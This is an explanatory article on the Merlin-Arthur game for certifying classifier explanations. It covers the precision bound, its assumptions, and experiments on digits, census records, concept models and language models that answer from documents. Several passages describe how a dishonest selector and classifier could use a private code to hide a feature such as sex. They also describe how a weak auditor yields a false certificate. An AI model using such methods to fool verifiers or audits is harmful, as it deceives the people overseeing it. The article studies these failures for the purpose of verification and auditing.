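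Finding κ this way requires searching through every collection of features, which is infeasible for real data. However, κ can never exceed the largest number of features in any one input. For rectangular patches of a fixed size, this limit is roughly the number of pixels. For runs of consecutive words in a text of d words, *Interactive Classification 3*, the next post in the same series, gives a limit of about d². If Merlin may choose any set of pixels, the limit grows exponentially with the number of pixels, and κ can too. This happens, for example, when one class has a single all-red image and the other has every image with exactly half of its pixels red, because the all-red image contains every one of those red patterns.

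Turan and colleagues suggest that κ is at most the number of concepts Merlin may show, but this doesn't follow. Arthur receives the concepts as a group, so the upper limit on κ is the number of possible groups. With 32 concepts from a vocabulary of 10,000, one of the settings they use, there are more than 10⁹² possible groups.

### When Morgana isn't perfect

A perfect Morgana has to try every feature she could send. This is possible for small tables. Wäldchen and colleagues use the example of a census dataset with 14 columns, where she has 3,432 ways to show seven columns, or 9,908 if she may also show fewer. For images, she has to be a trained network or a search algorithm, and she will miss some features.

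She doesn't need to find everything, though. She needs to find only the features that Merlin uses, and about as reliably as he does. The relative success rate α measures this. For each class, consider all inputs that contain some feature with which Merlin convinces Arthur of that class. Then

α = (Morgana's success rate on such inputs from the other class) / (Merlin's success rate on such inputs from this class),

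taking the lower of the two results. If Merlin always succeeds where he could and Morgana finds half of her openings, α is 1/2.

With random guessing, α depends on the number of attempts. If an input has K possible features, only one of which would fool Arthur, then n different guesses find it with probability n/K. (Wäldchen and colleagues print this fraction upside down.)

Even if Morgana uses the same algorithm as Merlin, α may not be close to 1, because her task can be harder than his. In another invented dataset, each class A image has only k non-zero pixels, whose values add up to a fixed total. For each of these images, some class B image contains the same k values among many others. Merlin shows the k non-zero pixels for class A and any k + 1 non-zero pixels for class B. Arthur checks the total and the count, and is always right. The k pixels are uninformative, since both classes contain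 them. To exploit this, Morgana would have to find k pixels in a class B image that add up to the right total. This is the subset sum problem, which is NP-hard, while Merlin only has to pick out non-zero pixels. Wäldchen and colleagues expect such differences to be small in most real data, but they don't prove it.

The value of α matters most in audits. Wäldchen (2023) suggests in *Hardness of Deceptive Certificate Selection* that regulators could require companies to use classifiers of this kind, with an auditor trying to fool Arthur. If the company's Merlin has much more computing power than the auditor's Morgana, the audit will overstate the classifier's soundness.

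### The main theorem

The second theorem allows all three players to make mistakes. Let B be the size of the larger class divided by the size of the smaller. Then

Pr(M) ≥ 1 − ε_c − (κ ε_s/α) / ( 1 − ε_c + κ ε_s/(α B) ).

The proof follows the reasoning about the fish.

1. Take the features with which Merlin convinces Arthur of one class. By completeness, at least 1 − ε_c of that class contains one of them.
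2. If an input from the other class contains one, Morgana has an opening. A perfect Morgana would use every opening, so at most ε_s of the other class could contain such a feature. Allowing for α, the share of the other class divided by the share of this class is at most ε_s/(α(1 − ε_c)).
3. That ratio describes the features as a group. A single feature can be worse, but on average by no more than a factor of κ.
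4. With equal classes, a feature whose odds of indicating the wrong class are r to 1 is wrong with probability r/(1 + r). Putting in the ratio from the previous steps gives the large fraction in the theorem. Unequal classes shift these odds, which is where B comes in.
5. Merlin's features may be worthless on the inputs where he fails to convince Arthur, so the proof subtracts another ε_c.

The theorem's bound can't be improved much in general. In the fish and fruit dataset, both errors are 1/7, κ is 6, and α and B are 1. The bound is 0.357 and the true precision is 0.5. With n fish and n fruits instead of six of each, the gap between the two is 1/(n + 1), which shrinks towards zero as n grows.

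A lower bound on precision gives a lower bound on information only if the precision bound is above 1/2. Suppose the classes are balanced and the theorem guarantees a precision of at least 0.3. Putting 0.3 into the information formula gives 0.119 bits, but the actual precision could be 0.5, in which case the features carry no information.

### Three selectors at the bank

Suppose Morgana tries everything, so α is 1. The bank approves half of its applicants, so B is 1 as well.

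| What Merlin shows | ε_c | ε_s | Bound on precision | True average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| i for the employed, s for the rest | 0 | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| e and i for the employed, e and s for the rest | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| e and p for the employed, e and s for the rest | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the first row, Arthur approves on a passing income or passing savings and refuses on a failing one. He is always right with Merlin's features. But Ana's savings fail, so Morgana shows him those and he refuses her. She can do the same to everyone whose income and savings disagree, which is half of each class. With κ = 2, the bound is

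1 − 0 − (2 × ½)/(1 + 2 × ½) = 0.5.

This guarantees no information, since a coin toss would match a decision equally likely to go either way half the time. The true precision is 0.75, and the true information is 0.189 bits.

The bound is loose here because κ reflects the worst collection of features in the data, which isn't the one Merlin uses. For approvals he uses only i = 1 and s = 1, and the ratio for those two is 2/3. The ratio for refusals is the same. With 2/3 in place of 2, the bound is exactly 0.75. If we knew only that each applicant has four features, and hence that κ ≤ 4, the bound would fall to 1/3.

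In the second row, Merlin also shows whether the applicant has a job. Morgana can still show Arthur Ana's failing savings, but only along with the fact that she is employed, and Arthur answers "don't know" to that pair. No applicant has a pair that Arthur accepts as evidence for the wrong decision, so the soundness error is zero. The term with κ is then zero, and the bound is 1 however large κ is.

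The third row gets the same certificate, although the bank's rule doesn't use the postcode. Every real applicant with a listed postcode has a passing income, so Morgana has no counterexample to show. Merlin could also show Ben's income and savings, although the rule didn't use his savings. The theorem certifies that the features carry information about the decision in the data, but not that they caused it.

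If the bank uses Merlin and Arthur to make its decisions, Arthur decides from the job and the postcode, and Ana is right to object to the postcode. If Arthur only imitates the bank's existing rule, the explanation is informative about that rule's decisions but wrong about how the rule works.

Wäldchen and colleagues accept this limitation and think that society must decide whether certified features amount to discrimination. They also show that a certified feature is either informative in the real world or misrepresented in the dataset. If Merlin consistently uses water as proof of a boat and Morgana can't exploit it, the dataset has too few pictures of water without boats. A strange feature with a good certificate can therefore help reveal a bias in the data.

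### What can be measured and what has to be assumed

Anyone with a test set can estimate both errors and the class imbalance. With 1,000 test cases from each class, the true values of ε_c and ε_s are at most about 4.7 percentage points above the measured ones, at 95% confidence. This assumes the test cases come from the same distribution as the inputs that matter, and that nobody used them to choose the players.

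Even small errors can greatly lower the guaranteed precision if κ is large. Suppose Arthur makes no mistakes on those test cases, so that both errors are at most 0.047, and α and B are 1. The guaranteed precision is then 0.91 if κ is 1, but only 0.62 if κ is 10.

Nobody can measure κ or α on realistic data. When Wäldchen and colleagues compare the bound with experiments, they assume that both are bounded by constants. Turan and colleagues write that the two "cannot in general be estimated from data", and they use the theory to motivate their method rather than to certify their results. They give Merlin and Morgana the same kind of network, which they offer as a reason to think that α isn't tiny.

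One could estimate the part of κ that concerns Merlin's own features by recording how often each feature appears in each class. But anyone with those frequencies could calculate the precision directly, without the theorem. The bound is therefore most useful when the frequencies are unavailable, which is also when nobody can check its assumptions.

A wrong assumption about α can produce a false certificate. Suppose the bank uses the selector that shows income or savings, and the auditor's Morgana is so weak that she never fools Arthur, so the measured soundness error is zero. An auditor who assumes that α is 1 will certify a precision of 1, when the true precision is 0.75.

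The theorem covers only two classes, so when there are more, Turan and colleagues apply it to one class against all the others. With 1,000 equally common classes, B is 999, which they note makes the precision bound more conservative. The information bound weakens much more. Whether an image belongs to a particular class has only 0.011 bits of entropy, because the answer is "no" 99.9% of the time. The theorem guarantees some information only if it first guarantees a precision above 0.999.

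### Could Merlin and Arthur exploit the correlations?

A large κ does harm only if Merlin and Arthur find the features that make it large. Wäldchen argues that finding them is hard. He proves that it is NP-hard to find the strategy for Merlin and Arthur that uses the least informative features while keeping completeness and soundness at a required level.

The proof reduces the densest subgraph problem, which is known to be hard, to this one. That problem is to choose k points in a network with as many links as possible between them. Each point becomes an input outside the class. Each link becomes two inputs inside the class, for which Merlin can show either an honest feature or an uninformative one that also appears in the inputs for the link's two end points. If he shows the uninformative feature, Morgana can use it to succeed on the inputs for both end points, and the soundness requirement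 allows her to succeed on at most k inputs. To use as many uninformative features as possible, Merlin therefore needs the k points with the most links between them.

Under a further conjecture about such networks, no fast algorithm can guarantee a deception within a factor of roughly m^(1/8) of the worst possible, where m is the number of available features. This factor grows slowly with m. With a million features it is about 5.6, so the theorem doesn't rule out a fast algorithm that always achieves a sixth of the maximum.

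Wäldchen also warns that deception could still happen, since these are worst-case results and typical datasets may be easier to exploit. Someone who assembled the dataset could also plant the correlated features, and so would not need to search for them.

The other obstacle is that a code has to work on new data. A set of features that Merlin and Arthur found in the training set may not appear in the same pattern in the test set, and then the measured errors will be high. This is plausible for accidental patterns, but *Interactive Classification 3* calls the argument highly speculative and doesn't verify it on real datasets.

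### What earlier games assumed

Hostile selectors were in use before the Merlin-Arthur classifier. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) sets up a three-player game for each class of text. For the positive class, one selector picks words from positive reviews. A second picks words from negative reviews and tries to pass them off as coming from positive ones. A third player tries to tell the two selections apart.

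Suppose "refreshing" appears in 30% of positive reviews and 5% of negative ones. The honest selector can show the word in up to 30% of its reviews, but the hostile one can show it in at most 5%. Full stops appear in nearly all reviews of both kinds, so the hostile selector can copy any pattern made of them. Chang and colleagues prove that the hostile selector's best reply is to copy the honest one's frequencies as far as its own texts allow. The honest selector therefore does best with words that are more common in its own class and together carry the most information about it.

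Their proof assumes that words occur independently within a class, that the selectors choose each word without regard to the others, and that the players are optimal. The first assumption fails in almost every sentence of real text. The result also gives no numerical bound for players who are good but not optimal. Wäldchen and colleagues drop all three assumptions, but their bound depends on κ and α instead.

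*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021) gave this family of games its name. Its prover argues for an answer whether or not the answer is correct, so one player plays the roles of both Merlin and Morgana. The paper analyzes equilibria in which the verifier is never wrong, assuming that a perfect strategy exists and that training can reach it. A perfect strategy often doesn't exist if Merlin may show only a few pixels. The Merlin-Arthur bound doesn't require an equilibrium, so one can stop training at any point and measure the current players' errors.

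*Prover-verifier games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) applies a similar game to the written answers of language models. The verifier commits to a strategy, then the prover gives its best response. The paper proves that solving this game is equivalent to finding a perfectly legible way of answering, in which the verifier accepts correct answers and can't be fooled by incorrect ones. The proof doesn't limit what the prover can compute, whereas α is meant to account for such limits.

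Two other designs look similar but would need extra conditions to give a bound like this one. In a debate, Arthur sees the features from Merlin and Morgana together. Wäldchen and colleagues construct a case where this lets Merlin and Arthur keep using a private code. Each input is a pair of neighbouring whole numbers, such as 3 and 4, and the class depends on whether the odd number is the lower one. Every number except those at the ends of the sequence belongs to one pair of each class, so it doesn't indicate the class on its own. Merlin always shows the lower number, and Arthur chooses the highest pair that contains every number shown. For 3 and 4, Merlin shows the 3, and Arthur chooses 3 and 4 over 2 and 3. If Morgana adds the 4, Arthur still chooses 3 and 4. If he saw only the 4, he would wrongly choose 4 and 5, but in a debate he also sees Merlin's 3.

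In the other design, the selector sends its features to a friendly classifier and everything else to a hostile one. The selector wins if the friendly classifier gets the class right and the hostile one can't do better than chance. In the bank example, ignoring the postcode, the selector that shows only income or savings wins this game. The features it leaves out give no information about the decision, as in the ROAR test. But the same selector has a soundness error of 1/2 in the Merlin-Arthur game.

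## Tests of the Merlin-Arthur bound on data

The Merlin-Arthur bound depends on two quantities, κ and α, that nobody can measure on realistic data. Wäldchen and colleagues tested whether they cause problems in practice by training the three players on handwritten digits, which are simple enough that the true precision can be counted and compared with the bound. They also used census records to test whether a dishonest Merlin could hide discrimination.

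### Training the three players

Arthur is a neural network with one output for each class and one for "don't know". Each selector picks at most k features, and a fixed or random value replaces the rest. Training uses two losses:

Merlin loss = −log P(right class), given Merlin's features,

Morgana loss = −log [ P(right class) + P(don't know) ], given Morgana's features.

Merlin tries to lower the first and Morgana tries to raise the second. Arthur tries to lower a mixture of the two,

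(1 − γ) × Merlin loss + γ × Morgana loss,

where γ sets how much soundness counts. At γ = 0, Arthur pays nothing for being fooled, so he and Merlin are free to develop a private code, as the selector and guesser in L2X do.

Arthur first learns from complete inputs. Training then alternates between masked inputs and complete ones.

The two main kinds of selector are optimisers and networks. An optimiser searches for the best mask separately for each image, in up to 200 steps, allowing partial weights during the search and keeping the k largest at the end. A network learns to produce a mask in one pass, which is faster. But a Morgana network has little to learn from while Arthur can't be fooled, and its training can break down. If Arthur later becomes vulnerable, the network takes time to adapt, whereas an optimiser can find the weakness at once. Wäldchen and colleagues therefore also tried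 a hybrid, with a network as Merlin and an optimiser as Morgana.

### Hiding "sex" in census records

In the census experiment, the classifier had to accept men and reject women. Merlin could show Arthur only one feature from each person's record and was penalized for showing "sex". Wäldchen and colleagues removed "relationship" and "marital status" from the main experiment because both reveal a person's sex too easily, then put them back in a second version. Where they required soundness, they set γ to 0.67 and kept only classifiers with a soundness of at least 90%.

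| Soundness required? | Penalty for showing "sex" | What Merlin shows | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | none | sex | Arthur discriminates successfully |
| no | 3.5 | education for men, working hours for women | Arthur discriminates successfully |
| yes | 3.5 | sex | Arthur discriminates successfully |
| yes | 10 | other features | accuracy falls to 0.45 |
| yes, with the two removed features restored | 10 | mostly relationship | accuracy of 0.71 |

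The second row shows a private code in which education signals a man and working hours signal a woman. Everyone's record contains both features, so Morgana can break the code by showing a man's working hours or a woman's education. Once Arthur has to resist her, Merlin must either reveal "sex" or lose much of the accuracy.

Wäldchen and colleagues describe 0.45 as close to chance and conclude that the discrimination stops. That would follow if Arthur always answered, but he can abstain. If most of the other 55% are abstentions, he is still sorting nearly half the applicants by sex. The limit of one feature also helps keep the score low. An ordinary network that never saw "sex" reached 75% accuracy from the remaining features, so a Merlin allowed more features could probably do better than 0.45 with honest proxies.

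The last row agrees with the theory, since "relationship" includes values such as "husband" and "wife", which reveal a person's sex. But the theorem guarantees a precision of only 0.59, or about 0.02 bits, with an accuracy of 0.71 in both classes, a soundness of 90%, and κ and α both equal to 1.

The same manipulation worked much better on standard explanation methods. Wäldchen and colleagues trained six ordinary networks to predict sex while keeping the feature "sex" out of their explanations, one for each explanation method, including Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT. Each network was about 98% accurate, and none of the explanations gave "sex" much weight.

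### Counting precision on digits

In the digit experiments, Arthur had to tell 2s from 4s, or 6s from 9s. To estimate a feature's precision, Wäldchen and colleagues looked for every image in the dataset with the same values in the pixels Merlin had chosen, then counted how many belonged to the right class. One feature from a 4 appeared in 13 images, all 4s, and one from a 2 appeared in 16 images, all 2s.

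The bound stayed below the measured precision in every set-up. It was close for large masks but fell sharply for small ones, partly because Arthur tended to recognise one of the two digits much less often than the other. Suppose he recognises 95% of 6s and 30% of 9s from Merlin's features, and Morgana never fools him even with a perfect search. The theorem uses his success rate on the worse class, so it guarantees a precision of only 0.3. But Merlin's features determine the class for 62.5% of images, so the true average precision is at least 0.625. Wäldchen and colleagues suggest training Arthur to do equally well on both classes.

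The bound was tightest when Merlin and Morgana used the same method. In the hybrid, Merlin had to apply what he had learned from the training images, while Morgana could search each test image directly. This made her the stronger player, so the bound calculated from the measured errors understated the quality of Merlin's features.

Wäldchen and colleagues take these results as evidence that κ and α are modest on this data, but the test isn't very hard. Fewer images match a larger mask, and a feature that appears in only one image has a measured precision of 1 whatever it shows. The measured precision is therefore least reliable for large masks, where the bound looks best. Handwritten digits are also much simpler than most data people want explained.

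A separate experiment with five digits measured how much Merlin and Arthur relied on a code. Arthur's error rate P_e limits how uncertain the class can be once one knows what Merlin chose to show. With n classes, Fano's inequality puts this uncertainty at no more than

H_b(P_e) + P_e log₂(n − 1).

If the features leave more uncertainty than the formula gives for Arthur's error rate, the difference must come from a code in Merlin's choice of features. For example, suppose the features leave 2 bits of uncertainty about which of the five digits is shown, but Arthur is wrong only 5% of the time. The formula gives 0.39 bits, so at least 1.61 bits come from the code. Without Morgana, Arthur's error rate stayed low as the masks shrank, even though the features carried less information about the digit. With her, the measured information from the code fell to zero and his error rate rose.

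### Concepts instead of pixels

Pixel masks are hard to search over and often hard to interpret. The Neural Concept Verifier of Turan and colleagues uses concepts instead of pixels in the same game. For photographs, it uses CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, to score each image against 10,000 common words and phrases. Merlin and Morgana each choose 32 of these scores, and Arthur sees only the chosen scores. For CLEVR-Hans, a set of computer-generated scenes, another pretrained model describes the objects, and Merlin and Morgana each choose 12 of 64 features.

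The bound then applies to one class against the others. The completeness error for a class is the share of its images that Arthur fails to recognise from Merlin's concepts. The soundness error is the share of images from other classes that Morgana gets Arthur to assign to that class. These two errors go into the same formula as before, with κ, α and B also measured for that class against the rest.

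Turan and colleagues compared their method with ordinary image networks, the pixel version of the game, and concept models without a game. One dataset, COCOLogic, sorts photographs by logical rules about the objects in them. In the table, single figures are percentage accuracy, and pairs are completeness and soundness.

| | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | COCOLogic | CLEVR-Hans3 | CLEVR-Hans7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
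| Ordinary network | 81.5 | 76.0 | 65.8 | 97.9 | 98.7 |
| Linear concept model | 75.4 | 68.6 | 58.8 | 95.4 | 89.1 |
| Non-linear concept model | 79.3 | 69.0 | 70.1 | 98.1 | 97.8 |
| Game with pixels | 15.3 / 96.3 | 35.1 / 99.7 | 42.6 / 97.7 | 96.6 / 99.99 | 97.6 / 99.9 |
| Game with concepts | 83.3 / 99.99 | 67.0 / 99.9 | 75.4 / 97.9 | 98.9 / 100 | 97.9 / 100 |

The pixel game on CIFAR-100 shows why soundness is of little use by itself. Arthur is wrong on only 3.7% of Morgana's masks, but he correctly classifies only 15.3% of images from Merlin's masks. The comparison with concepts is slightly uneven because 32 pixels cover about 3% of a CIFAR-100 image, while each CLIP score summarises the whole image.

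Arthur's accuracy before the game started, when he received every concept, is a better baseline for measuring the accuracy lost in the game. It was 86.0% on CIFAR-100, 81.4% on COCOLogic and 77.1% on ImageNet. Against this baseline, the loss was small on CIFAR-100 but 10 points on ImageNet.

Morgana made a large difference to soundness. When Turan and colleagues set γ to zero, soundness fell to 37.9% on CIFAR-100 and 10.4% on ImageNet, while completeness stayed high. Even a small positive γ restored most of the lost soundness.

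Turan and colleagues report results that show how large the bound could be, but they don't calculate it. On ImageNet, the average completeness is 67%, so for a typical class the theorem can't guarantee a precision above 0.67. That is far below the 0.999 needed to guarantee any information with 1,000 classes. The concepts are probably still informative, since Arthur picks the right one of 1,000 classes two times in three while resisting Morgana. On CLEVR-Hans3, which has three classes, the guarantee is much stronger. If all three have the average completeness and the soundness error is really zero, the theorem guarantees about 0.83 of the 0.92 bits needed to tell whether an image belongs to a given class.

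Even a strong bound would cover only the step from concepts to class. CLIP computes its scores from the whole image, so the score for "candle" could depend on a dinner table, and nothing in the game would reveal this. The vocabulary also includes many class names. For ImageNet's candle class, the concepts Merlin chose most often were "candle", "candles", "advent", "yen" and "cover". The first two are surely informative, but they explain very little because they just repeat the class name.

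The game also can't remove a shortcut (a misleading correlation) that holds throughout the training data. Some versions of CLEVR-Hans3 contain a shortcut in the training images but not in the test images. When every training image had the shortcut, the concept game scored 94.2% on the test, slightly below the non-linear concept model's 95.0%. When 1% of the training images lacked it, the game scored 97.1% and the other model 94.8%. This fits the theory, because Morgana needs at least a few counterexamples in the training data.

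### Language models that answer from documents

*Bounding Hallucinations* (Deiseroth, Höth et al., 2025) adapts the game to language models that answer questions from retrieved text, with the model as Arthur. The selectors, Merlin and Morgana, hide one sentence at a time and record how the model's answer probabilities change. Merlin then hides the 60% of sentences whose removal does least harm to the right answer, and Morgana hides the 60% whose removal most favours a wrong one. Both hide sentences by blocking the model's attention to them, which leaves no visible gaps.

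Arthur trains on the original text as well as both edited versions. With Morgana's text, either the right answer or a refusal counts as sound. Deiseroth and colleagues tested three models with 1 to 4 billion parameters on three sets of questions. On HotpotQA, where every question has an answer in the text, the smallest model's soundness was 26% after ordinary fine-tuning and 90% after training with the game. Its accuracy on the original text was 80% and 83%, respectively. On TriviaQA, soundness did not improve for any model.

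The training seems useful, but the information bound is much less convincing. It covers only questions that Arthur already answers correctly from the full text, and it is calculated with κ and α set to 1. With completeness and soundness both at 90%, the bound is 0.28 bits. It would fall to 0.14 bits if κ/α were 2, and to 0.005 bits if κ/α were 5.

Some of the published scores also don't match the published error rates. On TriviaQA, the smallest model has a completeness of 99% and a soundness of 91% whether it is trained with ordinary fine-tuning or with the game. The paper's formula gives about 0.55 in both cases, but the paper reports 0.03 for fine-tuning and 0.29 for the game.

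A more basic problem is that the theorem requires two classes of input. Deiseroth and colleagues treat the right answer as one class and every wrong answer as the other. But wrong answers are Arthur's outputs, and it isn't clear which questions belong to the second class. The scoring would also give a perfect score to a model that had memorised every answer, because it would be right without reading Merlin's text or Morgana's.

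*Bounding Hallucinations* (2026), a later article by Parcalabescu, one of the researchers, corrects this last problem by counting only a refusal as sound when Morgana has removed the evidence. It also reports a test on 100 legal questions about a German hydrogen pipeline, including 22 that the case file doesn't settle. A 30-billion-parameter model trained with the game recognised 20 of the 22, and the same model without that training recognised 11. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 each recognised 16, and Claude Opus 5 recognised six. Each model answered once, and Parcalabescu works for the company that developed the method. The results are good evidence that the training teaches models when to abstain, but they don't test the bound.

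A weak Morgana can produce a false certificate, as in the bank example, because she misses Arthur's mistakes. Parcalabescu writes that a weak Morgana makes the score "only pessimistic", but that is true of a weak Merlin, who misses good evidence.

### What an audit would need

An auditor's Morgana can test a company's classifier only if the company built it for the Merlin-Arthur game and Arthur makes the real decisions from Merlin's features alone. If the company runs an ordinary model on the complete file and uses Merlin only to write the explanations, the error rates don't show how that model decides.

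The Merlin used in the test must also be the one in daily use. In the digit experiments, the optimiser searches for features that support the correct class, so it has to be given that class. The language-model version also needs the correct answer. Past cases have known outcomes, but a new applicant has none yet, so a company would need a Merlin that works from the applicant's file alone, and its completeness could be lower.

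The auditor's Morgana should be at least as strong as the company's Merlin. If she only has to choose a single feature from a census record, she can try every option. For larger inputs, the hybrid digit experiment suggests using an optimiser that searches each test case directly, since a Morgana who is too strong only makes the bound more cautious. This optimiser follows Arthur's gradients, so the auditor needs access to the network and not just its answers.

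If Morgana never fools Arthur, either he has no weaknesses or she failed to find the ones he has. In the second case, α is zero and the bound is undefined. The 100% soundness on CLEVR-Hans could reflect either case, and Turan and colleagues accept that their soundness figures apply only to the kind of Morgana they trained. An auditor could give her more steps and starting points to see whether she begins to succeed, and could also train a second Arthur with a known private code to check that she can break it. Passing both tests would not prove that α is close to 1, but failing either would be a good reason to reject the certificate.

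The auditor should choose the test cases too. Wäldchen and colleagues show that if the test data differ from the real applicants, the auditor has to add the size of the difference to both error rates. They measure this difference within each class, as the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same group of cases. A gap of 5 percentage points lowers the guaranteed precision about as much as the sampling error from 1,000 test cases per class, and is added to that error.
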